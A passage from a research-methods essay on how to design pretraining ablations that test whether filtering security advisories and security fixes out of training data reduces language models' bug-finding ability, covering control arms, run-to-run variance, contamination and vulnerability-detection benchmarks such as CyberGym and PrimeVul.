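A researcher who can run only three arms should keep these three, and one who can run only two should omit the unfiltered arm. The remaining arms help locate the cause of a drop in bug finding, so they matter less until a drop appears. Comparing the messages-stripped arm with the unfiltered and commits-removed arms separates the effect of the labels from that of the code changes.

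The prose-removed and commits-removed arms also show whether one source can make up for the other. If removing prose lowers the score by 2 points, removing commits lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 12, then 7 of the 12 points are lost only when the model has neither source.

#### Matching the random removal

The ordinary text removed from the control's training data has to resemble the security text in ways that affect programming skill. Random web pages are mostly material such as news and shopping, and a model can train without a few billion tokens of it and be no worse at C. The researcher can sort documents into bins by language (human or programming), length, share of code, and quality, using the quality scores that developers already compute to rank web pages. If the filter removed 40 million tokens from the bin of long, well-written English pages that are about a fifth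 code, the researcher removes 40 million tokens of ordinary text from the same bin for the control. For commits, the size of the change is a better basis for matching than the length of the file.

It is harder to match the text removed from the control by subject. The filter also removes some non-security text about networks and operating systems, so the control should probably lose some too. But pages about memory management that passed the filter are among the most likely to contain security text it missed, so removing them could remove security text from the control too. Matching broad subjects, such as systems programming or web design, seems a reasonable compromise.

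### Token counts and replacement data

Without replacement data, a filtered model would train for fewer steps than the others, and a small general weakness could be mistaken for a loss of bug-finding ability. In the earlier example, the filter removed 4 billion of 500 billion tokens. That 0.8% shortfall would probably matter little and is easy to avoid, but the choice of replacement data matters more.

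| Replacement | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| General web pages | Exaggerates the drop, because the model sees less code and technical writing |
| Technical writing on other subjects | Keeps the technical share, but may bring in security text that the filter missed |
| Commits that add features or rename things | Keep the share of code without adding practice in spotting mistakes |
| Ordinary bug fixes | May hide the drop by teaching bug finding |

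An ordinary bug fix has the same form as a security fix. A commit with the message "fix crash on last item" might correct a loop that reads one item too many, much like the flaw in the shop's price function. Suppose that removing the security commits lowers a model's bug-finding score by 6 points, and adding an equal number of extra ordinary bug fixes raises it by 4. The researcher would measure a drop of 2 points. That is the correct figure for what security fixes add beyond ordinary fixes, but it greatly understates what they add beyond code in general.

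The random-removal control cancels the effect of the replacement data only if the effects of that data and the security text are additive. If a model learns the same thing from ordinary fixes and security fixes, training on both makes it hardly better than training on either alone, and the difference between the two arms shrinks. Feature commits are therefore the better default replacement for security commits. An extra arm with ordinary bug fixes would then test whether the word "security" matters or whether any labelled repair works as well.

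*SecPI* (2026), a study of training models to write safer code, used a similar control during fine-tuning. It compared a training set of security-critical programming tasks with one that excluded such tasks and with a set of standalone contest problems. It concluded that practical tasks requiring outside libraries were important. If the contest problems had been the only control, a difference in realism could have looked like a difference in security content. All three sets included answers written under a prompt that asked for secure code, so excluding security-critical tasks did not exclude security reasoning.

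Replacement text can also raise scores without teaching anything true. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite hazardous biology papers with false information, expecting that training on the result would further reduce their filtered models' knowledge. Instead, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. Fake advisories or altered exploit writeups would be poor replacements for the same reason.

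#### Whether identical settings are fair

Using the same learning rate for all arms can give misleading results, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. They trained models of 125 million parameters on two versions of one web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better results at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one.

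Their explanation starts from a single training step. For learning rate η, the change in loss on test data is approximately

Δloss ≈ −ηg + ½η²h

where g measures how well the training data points the model towards lower test loss, and h measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose corpus A has g = 3 and h = 40, while corpus B has g = 2 and h = 10. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the order reverses.

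Wang and colleagues recommend very small learning rates for comparing pretraining corpora with small models. At those rates, their ranking of 23 corpora nearly matched the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters. But they ranked the corpora by loss, and a model that learns so slowly would probably be useless at finding bugs. The arms of a security ablation also differ in only about 1% of their text, so changing the learning rate seems less likely to reverse their ranking. It would be sensible to check this in a small pilot by repeating the two main arms at a second learning rate.

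### Adding the text back

If a model finds fewer bugs after filtering, the cause might be the loss of security text or the loss of unrelated text that the filter also removed. Researchers can test this with an add-back arm, in which they further train copies of the model that was trained without all of this text. They give one copy the removed security text and another the removed unrelated text, then see which restores the lost ability.

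Any further training may change the score, so another copy should train on the same amount of matched ordinary text. If the filtered model finds 35 flaws, then 41 after more training on security text and 37 after more training on ordinary text, the security text accounts for about 4 of the 6 recovered flaws. All copies should also train on some ordinary code to preserve their programming ability. Mixing in unrelated text need not weaken the test much, although O'Brien and colleagues found only that adding Wikipedia text did not strengthen their retraining attack.

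The final score is better evidence than the speed of recovery, which depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Even full recovery shows only that security text can teach bug finding to a model that already programs, not that the same text, scattered through pretraining, taught the original model. Text near the end of training may have more influence than the same text earlier. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added faint numerical noise to some training text and tested whether they could detect it later. Noise added late was easier to detect, which they take as evidence that recent data has a disproportionate effect.

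### Keeping 0%, 10%, 50% and 100%

A dose series trains models with different amounts of the security text. The everything-removed and unfiltered arms already supply the 0% and 100% doses, so the series needs only two more arms, at 10% and 50%. The 10% sample should be part of the 50% sample. Near-copies should be kept or dropped together, because otherwise a 10% sample of a corpus with many duplicates could include at least one copy of most advisories.

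The intermediate arms show how quickly bug finding improves as security text is added. If the four models find 24, 36, 39 and 40 flaws, most of the benefit comes from the first tenth of the text, and a developer would need an extremely thorough filter to reduce bug finding much. Scores of 24, 26, 32 and 40 would mean that even an imperfect filter helps. Testing only the two end points would give 24 and 40 in both cases.

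A small share of the training data can teach a model some skills. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with synthetic mathematics problems, and the model became significantly better at solving them, including some that needed more steps than any in training. Security text might be a larger share, about 0.5% of a corpus. But the mathematics problems closely resembled the test, whereas security advisories do not much resemble a request to search a program for flaws.

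The real doses also differ from the nominal ones. A filter that finds 95% of security text leaves 5% in every arm, so nominal doses of 0%, 10% and 50% are really 5%, 14.5% and 52.5%. Four similar scores could therefore mean that the missed 5% was enough to teach bug finding. The series does help to rule out chance, since four equally good models would score in the predicted order only one time in 24.

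### How much identical runs differ

Two models trained with the same data and settings still score differently, because each run starts from random weights and uses its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Error bars on a single model's test score usually cover only the choice of test questions, not this variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, used repeats of the same recipe as the control condition. Its 1,000-question test implied an error of about 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

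*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives perhaps the most useful figures on how much scores vary between pretraining runs. The team trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the models averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. On HellaSwag, which has over 10,000 questions, the standard deviation was only 0.12 points, so the noise depends heavily on the test. Smaller models can be noisy too. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora and found standard deviations of up to 2 points. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points from random choices alone in models of similar size.

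If s is the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two arms, the number of runs each arm needs is approximately

n ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses the HumanEval figure of 1.75 for s.

| True difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 3 points | 6 |
| 2 points | 13 |
| 1 point | 49 |

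The formula is too optimistic when there are few runs, so it is wise to add one or two runs to the first two rows. Three runs per arm, more than most pretraining studies use, would reliably detect only differences of at least 5 to 6 points, which is nearly half the score of a model that solves about 12% of the problems. A single run per arm gives no estimate of the noise. The biology filter's effect was large enough to show without repeated runs, but nobody knows whether the effect of security text is as large.

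Halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter, so a better test can help more than extra training runs. Measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer is far less noisy than counting correct answers, and a larger test set also reduces noise.

#### Sharing seeds between arms

The researcher can give each filtered model the same starting weights and data order as an unfiltered partner, and put replacement documents where the removed ones were. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested three such pairs of 3-billion-parameter models on grammar. The baseline scores varied by 1.6 points, and the differences within pairs varied slightly less, from −0.3 to +0.9.

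Sharing seeds between runs probably won't reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for models of 300 million parameters, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Fixing one source of randomness hardly reduced the spread, apparently because even a small disturbance leads training to a different end point. Swapping 1% of the documents may be enough to do the same. Sharing seeds is still worth doing because it takes no extra compute.

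Seeds also affect which questions a model gets right. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with different seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, but their answers agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a filtered model misses twenty flaws that its unfiltered partner finds, the filtering may not be the cause, because two unfiltered models with different seeds might differ by as many.

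#### What checkpoints can and cannot replace

Scores also vary during a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science test varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. When they trained models with different seeds, the tests that varied most between late checkpoints also varied most between seeds (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Researchers can therefore use one run to identify tests that are too noisy to use. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so checkpoints can't replace repeated runs. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints improves comparisons with little extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues compared corpora on an average of 30 tests, averaging over checkpoints raised the share of correct choices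 from 68.9% to 71.3%.

### Cheaper designs

| Design | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Filter only the annealing data | The effect of security text earlier in pretraining |
| Mask the loss on security tokens | What a model learns from reading text it does not have to predict |
| Continue training an open checkpoint | Whether the model needed the security text it had already seen |
| Remove text about some kinds of flaw | General habits that text about other flaws could teach |
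| Trace influential training examples | Whether the model could have learned the same thing elsewhere |

Filtering only the annealing data saves compute because all the arms share one long pretraining run. It also makes the results less noisy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's run three times with different data. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the three repeats, though scores on one of the tests ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Separate pretraining runs would have added more variation.

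O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models differed only in the annealing filter, so comparing them tests that filter's effect. The two models' biology scores were close, but both had already gone through filtered pretraining. An annealing filter might do even less for a model trained on half a trillion unfiltered tokens.

A compromise is to pretrain two models, one with security text and one without, and anneal each of them both with and without it. If annealing is a tenth of training, the four resulting models take as much compute as 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2 full runs. The researcher can then estimate the effects of early and late security text separately. Repeating only the annealing would understate the variation between runs, so the pretraining has to be repeated too.

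With loss masking, the model reads the security tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Every arm can keep the same documents in the same order, which avoids the problem of replacement data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also reports that masking damages neighbouring knowledge less than removing whole documents does. But the masked tokens still help the model predict later text. If the phrase "out-of-bounds read" comes before a repaired function, the model can learn to connect the phrase with the bounds check, because it is still trained to predict the check. Masking is therefore a weaker test than removal of whether security text is necessary.

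Continuing training from an open checkpoint avoids pretraining from scratch. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for such experiments on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. But the checkpoint has already been trained on security text, as Llama had been before security models were built on it. Starting from several checkpoints would help, since the early ones have been trained on less of this text. If adding security text helps an early checkpoint a lot and a late one very little, that suggests the model learned most of what the text teaches between those two checkpoints.

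Bordt and Pawelczyk also ran ten unrelated experiments in one training run, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens, and reproduced five earlier results. A security experiment could similarly choose half the kinds of flaw at random and remove only the text about those, then remove the text about the other half in a second run. Each model would serve partly as its own control because, if names and patterns matter, it should do worse on the kinds of flaw it never read about. But a model that has read thousands of advisories about integer overflow may acquire a general habit of looking for flaws and apply it to use-after-free. The experiment would miss that habit. The removed and remaining text are also much more likely to interact here than in a set of unrelated experiments.

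Influence tracing estimates which training examples contributed most to a particular answer. Older methods retrain tens to thousands of models with different examples left out, while newer ones approximate the result from a single trained model. A researcher could use tracing to estimate whether advisories or ordinary C code contributed more to a model's correct answer about the price function. However, if a model can learn the same thing from any of a thousand advisories, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so each may appear unimportant even though the group matters. Tracing can also overstate an advisory's importance, because the advisory may strongly influence an answer that the model would have learned from a textbook anyway. Tracing is therefore more useful for choosing which text to remove in an ablation than as a substitute for the ablation.

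### Fixing the predictions and analysis first

Before training starts, the researcher should publish a dated plan that names the arms, the filter threshold, the replacement data, the number of runs and one main result. A suitable main result is the difference in vulnerability discovery between the everything-removed and random-removal arms. Comparing five arms with the unfiltered one on ten tests would give 50 results, and two or three would be significant by chance even if security text had no effect. In the biology work, Chen and colleagues took their headline figure from one of several filter thresholds, a kind of choice the plan should settle.

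The researcher should also state in the plan how large a difference would matter. Suppose the researcher chooses 5 points. A measured drop of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 4, would then be evidence that any effect is smaller than 5 points. If the interval ran from −6 to 8, the experiment would be inconclusive. The plan should also include what each of the four accounts predicts for every test, and how far security knowledge must fall for the filter to count as successful. Without that threshold, the researcher could easily decide that the filter had failed after seeing an unwelcome result for bug finding.

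The experiment also needs a rule for runs that go wrong. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs by van der Wal and colleagues had sudden jumps in loss and unusual final scores. Researchers could repeat any run whose loss on general text jumps by more than a stated amount, deciding this without looking at its bug-finding score, and report the results with and without the original run.

A pilot on already released models takes little compute and can supply the noise estimates for the plan. Magnusson and colleagues released models trained on versions of one corpus with and without code, with three full runs of each version at a billion parameters. If a bug-finding test shows no difference between those two groups, it probably can't detect the effect of removing security text from the training data of models that size either.

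## Measuring bug finding in small models

The experiment's main result is the difference in vulnerability discovery between models pretrained with and without security text. But a model small enough to pretrain several times can't find flaws in real software, so both versions would score close to zero. The researcher therefore needs easier tasks that use the same skill and that a small model can partly do.

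### Why real software is too hard

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records the inputs that crash them. It compiles each program with a sanitizer, which stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. A model succeeds if its input crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it, which rules out inputs that trigger some other flaw.

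The benchmark has four levels. At level 0 the model gets only the code, so it has to find the flaw. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the fix.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of tasks at level 1, the best result for a model without extended reasoning. GPT-5 with extended reasoning solved 22.0% of a smaller sample. Three 32-billion-parameter models fine-tuned for software engineering solved at most 2.0%. At level 0, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws.

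Leading models have since become much better. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Mythos Preview at 83.1% in June 2026, though all the scores on its list come from the developers. According to Epoch AI, leading models cause a crash in at least 95% of tasks if a crash from any flaw counts. But the 32-billion-parameter models are a better guide to how models in an affordable ablation would perform, and the biology models of O'Brien and colleagues were only about a fifth of that size.

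Suppose filtering halves the share of such tasks that a model solves, from 1% to 0.5%. A researcher would need about 4,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the unfiltered model would solve roughly 15 and the filtered model 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tasks are harder without a description of the flaw, even for strong models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 tasks, each based on a known flaw in one of 139 open-source projects. The median task had 613,227 lines of code, and the model had to find a flaw, crash the program and repair the flaw. Three leading models repaired 83% to 87% of the flaws when they were given an input that crashed the program. When they had only the code, with limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task, they caused a crash in 40% to 68% of tasks. They found and fixed the flaw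 recorded in the benchmark in 16% to 22% of tasks, though other real flaws also counted as successes.

Discovery scores also depend heavily on the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 caused crashes in 40% of tasks with a $10 limit and 66% without it. Some newer tests barely separate the leading models. On Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026), which covers finding and patching security bugs, the top nine models scored between 74.6% and 80.4% in November 2026.

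### Five easier tasks

The easier tasks use minimal pairs, which are two versions of the same code that differ only in whether the flaw is present. Take the shop's price function with its bounds check in place:

```
int price(int n) {
    if (n < 0 || n > 9) return -1;
    return prices[n];
}
```

Changing the 9 to 10 creates the flawed version, which lets a customer read one item past the end of the list.

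| Task | What the model does | Score from guessing | What can distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code probability | Assigns probabilities to the flawed and fixed code | 50% | How common each version is in public code |
| Choosing a version | Says which of two versions has the flaw | 50% | A habit of choosing the first answer |
| Locating the line | Picks the faulty line in a function | 5% for 20 lines | Flaws that consist of a missing line |
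| Predicting output | Works out what the code does with a given input | Usually near 0% | Slips in arithmetic |
| Crashing input | Writes an input that makes the code fail | Varies by flaw | Flaws that almost any input triggers |

For code probability, the researcher gives the model the size of the list and the function up to the number, then compares the probabilities of 9 and 10. The model doesn't have to understand a question, so this works before any post-training. It can also detect changes that don't affect the final choice. Suppose the unfiltered model gives 9 a probability of 0.30 and 10 a probability of 0.20, while the filtered model gives them 0.27 and 0.22. The margins are

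ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41 and ln(0.27 / 0.22) ≈ 0.20

Both models prefer the correct number, so their accuracy is the same, but filtering has halved the margin.

This measure is limited because it reflects what programmers usually write. A model may assign a high probability to dangerous code because the code is common, even if it would label that code dangerous when asked. Longer text also has a lower total probability, so the comparison favours the flawed version whenever the fix adds a line. Pairs that differ in one number or symbol avoid the length problem.

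Asking the model to choose between two versions of the code tests recognition more directly. The researcher should show each pair twice, in opposite orders, so that a model that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. Finding the flawed line is harder because the model has to search, even if only through one function. If the flaw is a missing check, the answer key should accept both the line that reads the list and the place where the check belongs.

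A model can predict a program's output without knowing anything about security. The researcher might ask what `price(3)` returns, or whether `price(10)` in the flawed version reads inside the list. Asking what `price(10)` returns in that version would be a poor test, because C doesn't define the value. If the filtered model gets worse at predicting output, it has lost some ability to follow code, which may also explain a drop on the other tasks.

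Producing a crashing input is the task closest to CyberGym, and a sanitizer can score it automatically. The original price function would be a bad test because nearly any random number takes it outside the list. The researcher should measure how often random inputs succeed and choose functions where they rarely do. The first tests should need only short inputs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on flaws that inputs under 10 bytes could trigger, and succeeded only about 10% of the time on flaws that needed over 100 bytes.

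A pilot on released models of the planned size can show which tasks are usable. The best choice is probably the hardest task on which those models score clearly above guessing, with the probability they assign to code as a more sensitive backup measure. Models can't run code in any of these tasks, so the scores don't include any benefit from tools.

### PrimeVul and the semantic trap

Real minimal pairs already exist. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from public security commits. It includes 5,480 pairs of functions before and after a fix, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

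Pairs are useful because ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of bug finding here. About 97% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are harmless, so a model that calls every function harmless is about 97% accurate but finds no bugs. In paired scoring, the model judges each version separately and gets credit only if it flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs.

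The models tested in 2024 did far worse than random answers. StarCoder2, with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned on PrimeVul's training data, got both versions right in 2.3% of pairs and called both harmless in 88%. CodeGen2.5, which is the same size, got both right in 3.0%. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reported 37% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. That test used different pairs and supplied context that earlier tests had left out, because a function alone often doesn't show whether it is safe. The older scores are almost no evidence about today's leading models, but they are reason to expect poor results from models small enough to be practical for an ablation.

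#### Training against unrelated code

The choice of harmless examples can make a weak model look good. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (January 2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues described a failure they call the semantic trap. They combined PrimeVul with two other datasets and built two training sets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The harmless examples were patched versions of those functions in one set and unrelated functions in the other. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set. The table gives the results for one of them, Qwen3-8B, when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

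| Harmless code in training | Harmless code in the test | Flawed functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% | 84 |
| Patched | Patched | 72% | 62% | 66 |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97% | 94% | 73 |
| Patched | Unrelated | 77% | 75% | 66 |

The model trained and tested on unrelated code had an F1 of 84 against 66, but it also flagged 94% of patched functions as vulnerable. It had apparently learned what sort of function tends to have vulnerabilities. For example, the model may flag a function that reads image files because many past flaws were in such functions, and the function still reads image files after someone has repaired it.

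F1 obscures how poorly these models distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. About 56% of the functions in the patched dataset are vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 72. The model that flagged 97% of flawed functions and 94% of patched ones scored no higher. The model trained on patched pairs has a lower F1, 66, but distinguishes the versions slightly better, with a 10-point gap between the two rates instead of a 3-point gap. Researchers should report both rates, or the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right.

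The 94% may exaggerate the problem. The two test sets draw on the same pool of flawed functions, yet the model trained on unrelated code caught 84% of them in one test and 97% in the other. Perhaps its training data included some of the flawed functions in the second test, and it may have flagged the patched versions because they closely resembled code it remembered. Many labels in such datasets are also wrong. Huang and colleagues chose their sources partly because more than half of the labels in each were correct, a standard that allows almost half to be wrong. If a "fix" only tidied the code, no model could tell the two versions apart by finding a bug.

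Other checks also suggested shallow learning. Changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, such as renaming a function or adding comments, lowered F1 by 4 to 7 points for models that didn't write out their reasoning. Training models to write out their reasoning nearly removed this weakness but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed functions from patched ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on unrelated code, reasoning training reduced false alarms on patched functions from 94% to 65%, but it also reduced the share of flawed functions caught from 97% to 69%. The gap between the two rates grew only from about 3 points to 5.

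In an ablation, this shortcut could produce a false result. A model that reads thousands of advisories may learn that image parsers are often vulnerable, and a filtered model may not. If the test compared buggy code with unrelated code, the unfiltered model would score higher even if both models were equally bad at finding the mistake. Minimal pairs prevent this because both versions of the code do the same job. The association is still worth measuring separately because it helps in a real search. Anthropic's runs with Mythos Preview, for example, began with the files most likely to contain bugs. The researcher could give each model a list of functions and have it choose which to inspect first.

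### Scores that don't carry over

Even a high score on held-out data may not reflect bug finding. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) examined seven public collections of vulnerable and fixed functions. Removing duplicates and contradictory entries left only 100,745 of 304,726 pairs. In BigVul, a widely used collection, the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical in 94% of pairs.

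Li's team then trained models on each collection and tested them on BenchVul, a new hand-checked set with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions. After training on BigVul, UniXcoder, a small model for code, scored 77.6% on held-out BigVul functions but 51.9% on BenchVul, where guessing would score 50%. After training on CVEfixes, it scored 71.3% on held-out CVEfixes functions and 60.7% on BenchVul. After training on TitanVul, a cleaner collection that the team had assembled, it scored higher on BenchVul (76.7%) than on held-out TitanVul functions (58.4%).

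Li and colleagues credit the cleaner data, which probably explains part of the result. But BenchVul is probably also an easier test, since the model scored higher on it than on its own held-out data. BenchVul's functions can be understood without the surrounding code, and a language model wrote some of them to cover rare kinds of flaw. Adding training examples from the same generator raised the score to 87.4%, perhaps partly because UniXcoder had learned the generator's style.

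An ablation should therefore use at least two test sets from different sources and report results by kind of flaw, because an average can hide a change in any one kind. With TitanVul, UniXcoder scored 58% on use-after-free and 93% on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input.

Another reason not to fine-tune the arms as vulnerability detectors is that datasets like PrimeVul and TitanVul consist of labelled flaws and repairs, the kind of text that the filter removed. Fine-tuning on them would partly undo the filtering. If a small model can't handle a question's format without examples, the researcher can put a few ordinary bugs in the prompt and use the same ones for every arm.

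### Ordinary bugs, coding and a quiz

A fall on security pairs could mean that the filtered model is slightly worse at everything. To check, the researcher needs pairs with ordinary bugs that are about as hard to spot. These two loops add up the ten prices:

```
for (i = 0; i <= 10; i++) total += prices[i];
for (i = 0; i < 9; i++) total += prices[i];
```

Both loops should have `i < 10`. The upper loop reads past the end of the list, so the total could reveal something about the memory beyond it. The lower loop leaves out the last price, which gives the wrong total but exposes nothing. The two mistakes are in the same place and change the correct code by about the same amount.

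For real code, the researcher can match pairs on function length, number of changed lines and kind of change. A better check of difficulty is to run candidate pairs through released models of similar size and match the two sets on the models' scores. The researcher shouldn't use the models being compared for this, because choosing questions by the unfiltered model's answers would build its lucky guesses into the comparison.

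Equal difficulty matters because scores near the top or bottom of the scale change less. If the unfiltered model scored 95% on ordinary pairs and 64% on security pairs, a small general weakness might lower the score by one point on the ordinary pairs and four on the security pairs, which would look like a loss specific to security.

General coding ability should be tested separately, since a model could get worse at writing programs while still spotting mistakes in them. Small models solve few programming problems, so the probability they assign to a correct solution is again a more sensitive measure than the share they solve.

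The last matched test is a security quiz, which serves as a manipulation check by testing whether the filter removed the knowledge it was meant to remove. Its questions might cover what "use-after-free" means or which flaw a published CVE describes. WMDP includes questions on hacking, but the researcher should first drop those that a model can answer from the options alone, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. The unfiltered model has to score well above guessing so that the score has room to fall after filtering. If the quiz score barely falls, an unchanged bug-finding score is weak evidence about whether security text matters.

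### Asking with and without security words

To separate a loss of skill from a loss of vocabulary, the researcher should ask about every pair in three ways:

- **Security words:** Which version contains an out-of-bounds read?
- **Plain words:** Which version can read memory outside the list?
- **No hint:** Which version would be less safe to run on input from strangers?

Huang's team had models reply that the code was "safe" or "vulnerable", but a model that has rarely seen "vulnerable" used about software might handle those labels badly. Having models answer "A" or "B" avoids this problem. Names and comments in the code can also contain security terms, so a function called `check_overflow` should get a neutral name in both versions.

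Questions in plain wording may be easier or harder than questions in security terms for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. The unfiltered model was trained on both vocabularies, so it should score about the same on each version. If it does much better on one, the researcher should rewrite the questions before comparing arms. Averaging scores over several paraphrases of each question also makes the result less dependent on any one phrasing.

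Another useful test is to define the security term in the prompt, for example by explaining that an out-of-bounds read means reading memory outside a list, and then ask the question in security terms. If the filtered model then does as well as the unfiltered model, it had lacked only knowledge of the term. Measuring code probability doesn't involve a question, so an unfamiliar term in the question can't explain a drop on that measure.

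### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the researcher tests models on choosing a version, with these invented results:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security pairs | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| Ordinary-bug pairs | 66% | 65% | 1 point |

The ordinary pairs suggest that the filtered model is about one point worse in general, so the loss specific to security is

(64 − 60) − (66 − 65) = 3 points

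Guessing gives an expected score of 50%, and the unfiltered model scored only 14 points above that on security pairs, so a specific loss of 3 points is about a fifth of that margin.

It could still be chance. If a model's true score is p, its measured score on n pairs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose each set has 2,000 pairs and the samples are independent, meaning that each model answers its own random selection. The variances of the four scores then add up, and the standard error of the specific loss is

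√[(0.64 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 2,000] ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the test can't distinguish a real loss from none.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than 3 / 2.8, or 1.07 points. The sum of the four products above is 0.922, so each set needs

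n = 0.922 / 0.0107² ≈ 8,000 pairs

PrimeVul has only 5,480, even if the researcher uses its training pairs as well, which is fine as long as nobody trains on them.

#### Scoring both models on the same pairs

Giving both models the same pairs makes the test much more efficient. Both models get some pairs right because they are easy and others wrong because they are hard. Only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores.

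If the two models' answers were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 47% of security pairs. But similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models differing only in their seeds agreed about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Similar agreement here would cut the 47% to about 24%. Suppose this 24% is made up of 14% where only the unfiltered model is right and 10% where only the filtered model is right, so the filtered model's accuracy is still 4 points lower. For ordinary pairs, suppose the shares are 12% and 11%.

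The variance of a paired difference is the share of pairs on which just one model is right, minus the square of the difference, all divided by n. The standard error is now

√[(0.24 − 0.04² + 0.23 − 0.01²) / 2,000] ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. Reliable detection takes about 4,100 pairs in each set, roughly half as many as before. Building each ordinary bug from the same function as a security flaw, as in the two loops, might reduce the number further.

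If a fifth of the pairs labeled "security" differ only in something harmless, the specific loss shrinks from 3 points to about 2.4, and the test needs over 50% more pairs. Li and colleagues cite label error rates of 20% to 71% in existing datasets, so checking labels by hand may help more than collecting extra pairs. Pairs from the same commit also add less information than pairs from different commits, because a model that gets one right will often get the others right.

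The variation between training runs comes on top of all this, and more pairs won't reduce it.

### Answers in the training data

PrimeVul's pairs come from public security commits, so an unfiltered model's training data may include the answers. Suppose the commit that repairs the price function is in that data and the function is also in the test. The unfiltered model may have memorized which version came with the message "fix out-of-bounds read". The filtered model wasn't trained on the commit, so it has to find the flaw from the code alone. It would score lower even if the two models were equally good at finding new flaws.

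Contamination here inflates mainly the unfiltered arm's score, whereas it usually inflates every model's. The ordinary-bug pairs don't correct for this, because both arms keep ordinary bug fixes in their training data and any help from memory on those pairs is about equal. The unfiltered arm's whole advantage from memory on the security pairs would then look like a security-specific loss in the filtered model.

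A common check for memorization is to compare a model's success on flaws disclosed before and after the end of its training data. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in four models, and Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion for two. This evidence is limited because there were few recent flaws. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older CyberGym tasks but only 5.6% of the newer ones (8 of 142), and GPT-5.2 dropped from 21.7% to 13.0% on a harder benchmark. Other models showed almost no difference, so memory may well have played little part, but these tests were too small to rule out a gap of several percentage points. They also covered long tasks that require building an input, so the results may not apply to choosing between two versions of a function, which is much easier to do from memory.

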